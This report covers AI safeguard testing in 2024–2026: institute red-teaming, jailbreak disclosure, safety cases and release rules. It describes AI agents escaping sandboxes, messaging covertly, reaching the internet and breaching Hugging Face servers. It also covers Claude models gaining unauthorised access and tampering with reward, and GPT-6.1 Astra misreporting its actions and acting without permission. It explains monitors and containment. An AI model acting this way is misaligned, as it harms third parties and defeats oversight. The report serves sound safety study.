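OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger after the changes. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI concluded that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker before they succeeded. This is a plausible prediction, but the testers worked with account bans turned off, so they did not test it directly. An attacker who spread the work over many accounts might last longer than one using a single account.

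OpenAI also improved its monitoring against a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks and measured the improvement on the same set, so the result may overstate how well the monitoring handles other jailbreaks. AISI's continued attacks were a better check, even though working closely with OpenAI made AISI less independent than a newcomer would have been.

Anthropic gave both institutes similar access, including live scores from its Constitutional Classifiers and models with every level of protection from none to full. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two different kinds of repair. The company patched some prompt injections that got past early classifiers. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers, it restructured the whole safeguard system to address the underlying class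 of weakness. The paper does not give success rates before and after either change, although the separate red-teaming of later classifiers, described earlier, provides some evidence about the redesigned system.

| Cycle | What testers found | What the company changed | What verification it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Phi-3 | Failures across many kinds of harm | The models' safety training, over several rounds | A description of repeated rounds, without rates |
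| OpenAI, Atlas | A new class of prompt injections | The agent model and the safeguards around it | No rates before or after |
| OpenAI with CAISI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, combined into an attack that worked about half the time | Both flaws, within one business day | No retest described |
| OpenAI with AISI | More than a dozen vulnerabilities | Product settings, policy enforcement and classifiers | AISI's judgement that the safeguards were substantially stronger |
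| Anthropic with CAISI and AISI | Prompt injections and universal jailbreaks | Patches, and a redesign of the safeguards | A description of the repairs, without rates |

The companies wrote most of the public accounts of the institutes' work. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had in-depth access, but refers readers to the companies' posts for what they learned. An independent tester reassures the public less if the company being tested decides which results to publish.

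### Reports from people nobody invited

Outsiders also find failures and need somewhere to report them. A company may run a disclosure programme, which accepts reports, or a bug bounty, which also pays for them. Anthropic says public bounties bring in many reports from people with varied skills, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned risks related to AI, so even someone who found a reporting channel might not know whether the company accepted reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report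 jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix one once they learn of it.

In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how well the methods for reporting software flaws work for reporting ways to bypass AI safeguards. They started from the NCSC's software guidance and drew on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both organisations broadly welcomed bounties and disclosure programmes, which can help keep safeguards up to date after release and encourage people to report their findings responsibly.

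They also warned that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work. A company should define the programme's scope clearly, carry out its own review first and deal with the weaknesses it finds, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* already recommends giving every software report a unique reference number that both the finder and the organisation can use. Having a programme does not in itself make a model safer, and Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds the agencies' warning that a company without mature security management may mishandle the reports it receives.

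With ordinary software, whoever finds a flaw typically reports it privately to the vendor, which writes a patch, and the details become public after users have had time to install it. Jailbreaks fit this sequence less well because there may be no complete fix. The same attack may also work on other companies' models, so publishing the details could expose systems that nobody has fixed. AISI and the NCSC left open how companies should cooperate on attacks that transfer between models, and how to judge severity without knowing where people will use the model.

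*Mind the Gap* goes further and argues that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave take cybersecurity's disclosure system as their model. The two positions are closer than they sound, because *Mind the Gap* considers some of the shortcomings possible to address immediately. A reporting address, a reference number and a prompt reply are as useful for a jailbreak as for a software bug. The two cases differ later, when the company has to decide whom else to warn, what counts as fixed and when to publish.

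### The containment failure of July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a failure in which a finding didn't reach the people who make the fix. AI agents were working in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, during training and tests of their hacking ability. In May and June, agents exchanged messages and reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had allowed neither in many of these environments.

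By 4 July the agents' activity had overloaded the service and caused an outage. The next day the security team opened an incident. It blocked a known way to gain greater privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The repair covered the routes the security team knew about. In late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or why the communication mattered. They repaired the service without knowing that the agents that had damaged it were cooperating. They might have learned this from a shared record with an owner, and a retest that let agents look for new routes under close supervision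 might have shown that the repair was too narrow.

Over the following days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

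OpenAI had relied on a sandbox it had tested and validated, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws to get around it. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It had also left out many of the protections in its customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities. In a later evaluation, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

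The difficulty of the test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI now wants to train agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task appears impossible, which would address a cause that better isolation would not.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This calculation tests the monitors against the original failure, and OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make monitoring more sensitive to this kind of behaviour. The result is encouraging evidence that the monitors would catch the same behaviour again, but much weaker evidence that they would catch something different.

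OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company required before work could resume. The company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload separately. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

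The new rules call for stronger isolation, so that compromising one workload is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of the more capable Astra with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI says it also red-teamed the strengthened research environments, but it did not give the results in its August posts.

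OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May or the start of the repair on 5 July. These earlier events would be the most useful for understanding why the cycle broke down.

### Anthropic's account of August 2026

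OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. This happened because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. The models had also been running without their usual cyber safeguards.

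Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It then searched records of recent internal tests for similar failures. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources, but found faulty configurations that models had exploited. Searching past records is useful after any serious finding because the same cause may have produced failures that nobody noticed.

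Tests by outside partners have resumed under new rules. Partners must verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. Before the real test begins, they should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. They should confirm that each challenge is solvable. Anthropic asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet, because the models in the July incidents had been told they had no internet access when they did. This false statement may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

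Anthropic also had trouble with the simulated tasks, or environments, that it uses for reinforcement learning. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for problems such as rewarding cheating, and required a new certification for each repaired environment before it could be used again. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A team could also have someone with no stake in the environment check a sample of the dismissals, as testers do with replies that an automatic judge has passed.

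Anthropic suspected that cheating during training had contributed to the July incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that such training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause.

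Failures in use can also expose gaps in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Anthropic says its pre-release audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the July incidents. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a wrongly configured hacking challenge with no permitted solution, which a model passes only if it gives up or stays within its limits. Anthropic says it is still difficult to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

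## When is there enough evidence to release a system?

A team can close every finding its red team reported and still have an unsafe product. The number of closed findings depends on how hard the red team searched and leaves out every failure that nobody found. A badly worded summary also counts as much as a flaw that sends a user's mail to a stranger. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations missed the failures it saw in its model for long tasks, so no list of findings could have included them. OpenAI restored limited access only after adding monitoring of whole tasks and giving users more control.

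Before testing, a team should set a requirement for release that states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. If the email assistant's team sets no limit and then finds that 3% of malicious emails get a link through, the people who want to launch will find reasons to call 3% low. If everyone had agreed on a limit of 0.1% beforehand, they would have to improve the assistant or openly change the requirement. The requirement also determines how large the test must be. A limit of 0.1%, for example, requires about 3,000 trials with no failures, so a team that chooses its limit afterwards may find that its test was too small.

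### Five steps from a requirement to a decision

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out five steps for developers whose models could help users do serious harm. The same steps work just as well for the email assistant, whose figures are again invented.

The first step is to state the requirement. The institute suggests rewriting an existing policy, so that "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The requirement has to hold even when users ignore the policy, and it should name the attackers and any assumptions. The email assistant's team might write that a stranger with one week who can send email but cannot see the summaries should not find a message that shows a malicious link to more than one in 1,000 recipients. The team might add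 that no more than one in 100 ordinary emails may lose a link the user needs.

Next, the team lists its safeguards. Some, such as the rule about links, limit what an attacker can get from the system. Others, such as a block on senders with a record of fraud, keep attackers out. The institute also counts measures that keep these protections working over time as safeguards. The list will show if the only such measure is an engineer who reads complaints when there is time.

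The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from red-teaming, stored attacks and automated searches for new attacks. The institute wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or assess it. Suppose 3,000 stored malicious messages all fail, but after a week's work one of three outside testers finds a message that shows its link to 5% of recipients.

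The team then plans when to reassess the safeguards, since new attacks will appear and product changes can undo a fix. Finally, it judges whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the assistant meets the requirement and will keep meeting it. The institute recommends showing this justification to outsiders and possibly publishing a version without sensitive details.

In this case the assistant fails. The tester had the same access and time as the stranger described in the requirement, and 5% is 50 times the limit. The 3,000 clean trials don't offset this, because the senders never adapted their messages. The team could fix the fault and bring in new testers. It could also release a version that cannot display clickable links, which engineers can confirm by reading the program. It shouldn't rewrite the threat model to exclude people like the successful tester.

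A developer can follow all five steps and still have a requirement that is far too lenient. The email assistant's team can at least estimate how much harm its limit would allow. If scammers send the assistant's users a million malicious emails a year, a limit of one in 1,000 allows up to about 1,000 malicious links, and the company can consider whether that is tolerable. This reasoning is much harder to apply to a model that might help someone carry out a rare but disastrous attack.

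### From hours of red-teaming to an estimate of risk

A developer can justify releasing a system with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the simplest kind for AI an inability safety case, meaning an argument that the model lacks the ability to do a given harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep the risk low.

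*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could argue that its assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attackers in this example are novices with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). Bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so the developer lets them continue after an offence and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. The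 developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against time spent.

A model of attackers then turns this effort into risk. Expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how attackers vary in the time *t* they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the probability of success after that time. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference, called uplift, is the risk that the assistant adds.

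Safeguards lower the risk by costing attackers time. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests of an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*(protected)(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected)(*r*/*Q*)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but makes it later, and may give up first.

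Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year at a crime that would cost its victims $100 million, and each attacker gives up after 180 days. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and an unprotected assistant would raise that to 1%. From the red-team results, the developer estimates that an attacker needs 120 days to find a reliable way past the safeguards. That leaves 60 days of unrestricted help, which gives each attempt a 0.3% chance of success. The expected damage is $1 million a year without the assistant, $10 million with an unprotected one and $3 million with a protected one. The protected assistant therefore adds $2 million a year, so the developer could release it if it had set a limit of $2.5 million a year on added damage.

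The developer also has to show that it can react if the safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that kept a promise to correct the problem within one month, by restricting access if necessary, would therefore act in time. The argument does not work for harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave the fast harms as an open problem.

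The case also depends on the claim that helping novices is the only way the assistant could add serious risk. If the assistant would also help a well-funded criminal group, the estimate leaves out that group's attacks, even if the developer tested the safeguards carefully.

### When expert judgement drives the result

In the example, only the 120 days come from testing the safeguards. Experts estimate how many people will make an attempt, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do and how often people succeed without AI. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate the success rate with an unprotected assistant and the number of requests a novice would make per day. Experts also judge whether the red team's requests represent what real attackers would ask.

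The table shows what happens to the $2 million when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Damage the assistant adds per year |
|---|---|
| None | $2 million |
| Attackers make 20 attempts a year | $4 million |
| A success costs $200 million | $4 million |
| Attackers persist for 300 days | $8 million |
| Evading the safeguards takes 60 days | $5 million |
| Evading the safeguards takes 150 days | $0 |

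(These figures assume that unrestricted help gives a 0.1% chance of success after 30 days and 0.6% after 120, and that 0.2% of attackers succeed without AI if they persist for 300 days.)

The main objection to such models is that their results can depend more on guesses than on tests. Nobody knows how many people will attempt a crime that has hardly ever happened, and an estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Two honest teams with identical red-team results could therefore reach opposite decisions, and a dishonest team could choose inputs that give the answer it wants. Clymer and colleagues accept much of this, and call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

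One response is sensitivity analysis, as in the table. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can use it to identify the factors that most affect residual risk. Here, either doubling the number of attempts or assuming a more persistent attacker reverses the decision, so better evidence about attackers may be more useful than another month of red-teaming. If no plausible change reversed the decision, the uncertainty would matter much less.

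The other reply is to choose inputs that overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their model's assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. For instance, they let red-teamers answer the easiest requests first, although a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order. But combining several cautious inputs can greatly inflate the estimate. With 20 attempts, $200 million per success and attackers who persist for 300 days, the estimated harm added by the assistant rises to $32 million a year, 16 times the original figure. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

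It isn't always clear whether a high or a low estimate is more cautious. For example, a high estimate of how often attackers succeed without AI makes the assistant's added risk look smaller, even though the estimate sounds pessimistic.

Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right, because a company that releases a system without estimating the number of attackers is still assuming that there won't be too many. A model at least makes that assumption visible, so others can dispute it. The dollar figure deserves little trust unless the decision would be the same across the whole range of plausible inputs.

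### What third parties can and cannot verify

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes several ways outsiders can check a developer's evidence. They can rerun the developer's tests, which sometimes reveals scoring errors or results that depend on small changes in wording. This is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a limit. They can review whether a test measures what the developer claims, such as whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They can also check the safety case for faulty reasoning. A common error is to treat a lack of evidence of failure as evidence that the system is safe.

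Outside experts usually add more by attacking the system with their own methods, because a developer's staff may share the same blind spots. In the example of the $100 million crime, new testers might get past the safeguards in 60 days instead of 120, which would reverse the decision. Outside experts might also know more than the developer about how criminals behave.

Assessors' access determines what they can verify. Someone with only the public product can prove that a safeguard fails, but can't measure how much it helps, because that takes a version without the safeguard. Someone with only documents can find a gap in the argument, but can't confirm that the software matches the design described. To rerun a test, assessors need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum says these are often difficult to obtain. They also need the company's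 internal records to confirm that it reported the tests that went badly.

The Forum says assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and that training data and model weights should be protected. This is reasonable because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. But the Forum's members are the companies being assessed, so they are not neutral judges of how much information is necessary. Better security would weaken the case for withholding information, and RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has studied how to manage the risks of giving independent evaluators access to closed models.

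### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models.

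*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes more detail from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued without the user's permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused the week before.

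The comparison with GPT-6 Astra makes the decision easier to defend, because a developer needs much less evidence to reject a release than to justify one. It is hard to prove that a model is honest enough, but if the same tests show that it deceives users more often than the version users already have, the developer has a good reason to wait.

Outsiders still cannot check the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Journal's report did not name the two evaluations. The public statements also leave out the scores, the number of tests and the pass mark, so we can't tell whether OpenAI set the pass mark before testing or how far the model fell short. OpenAI published a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, describing the model's safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks. A similar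 account of the rejected model would be at least as useful to other developers because it would show them what a failing result looks like.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgement of the company's leaders, who have a commercial interest in the release.

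### Safety cases before training continues

A release decision comes too late for some risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, when no customer could use them. In late September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. thezvi doubted this would necessarily be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than current practice.

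By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents that should be off limits.

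This is a sensible way to test containment, but the testers are existing models, and a training run is meant to produce a more capable one. A safety case for training therefore has to include a forecast of what the new model will be able to do, and the developer has to repeat the tests as the model improves.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations.

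An agreed threshold would prevent a developer from choosing its limit after seeing the results. Perplexity is fairly easy to calculate, but it indicates how capable a model is and does not show whether anyone can monitor it, so developers would need a separate test for that. OpenAI also argues that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind rivals, and cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September. For now, no company has to follow this proposal.

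### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. These duties have applied since August 2025. Providers can show compliance through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that don't sign it must meet the Act's requirements by other means.

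The Code's chapter on safety and security is more specific than the Act about the release decision. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on that chapter, has a developer identify risks, analyse them and then decide whether they are acceptable. Under the Code, mitigations should also withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, so testing them only with ordinary requests would not be enough.

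California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must explain how they assess these risks, how they review their mitigations before a release and how they use third parties. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

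The legal duty is then only as strict as the framework the company has written, so a vague framework is easy to comply with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly relies on such frameworks for accountability, and examines what companies committed to in the 12 published by then.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal commitments under the California law and the EU rules, while the separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. The governance framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight.

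In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) gives voluntary federal guidance on the same questions. The January 2025 version is a second public draft. Its recommendations cover a model's whole life, from identifying possible misuse to responding to it after release.

| Document | Status | On finding weaknesses | On showing that mitigations work |
|---|---|---|---|
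| EU AI Act | Law | Evaluate the model and document adversarial testing | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Identify and analyse systemic risks | Use mitigations that withstand attack, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| California's frontier AI law | Law | Publish and follow a method for assessing catastrophic risks | Explain how the company reviews mitigations before release |
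| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft guidance | Anticipate and measure misuse | Manage the risk before release and respond to misuse afterwards |
| AISI's five steps | Voluntary guidance | Gather evidence from red-teaming and other tests | Justify the claim that safeguards meet a stated requirement |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Test whether a model reaches High or Critical capability | Minimise the associated risks "sufficiently" before release |

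None of these documents sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours of attack that safeguards must withstand. A regulator in Europe can challenge a company's judgement that a risk is acceptable, but the company makes that judgement first, using limits it has largely chosen itself.
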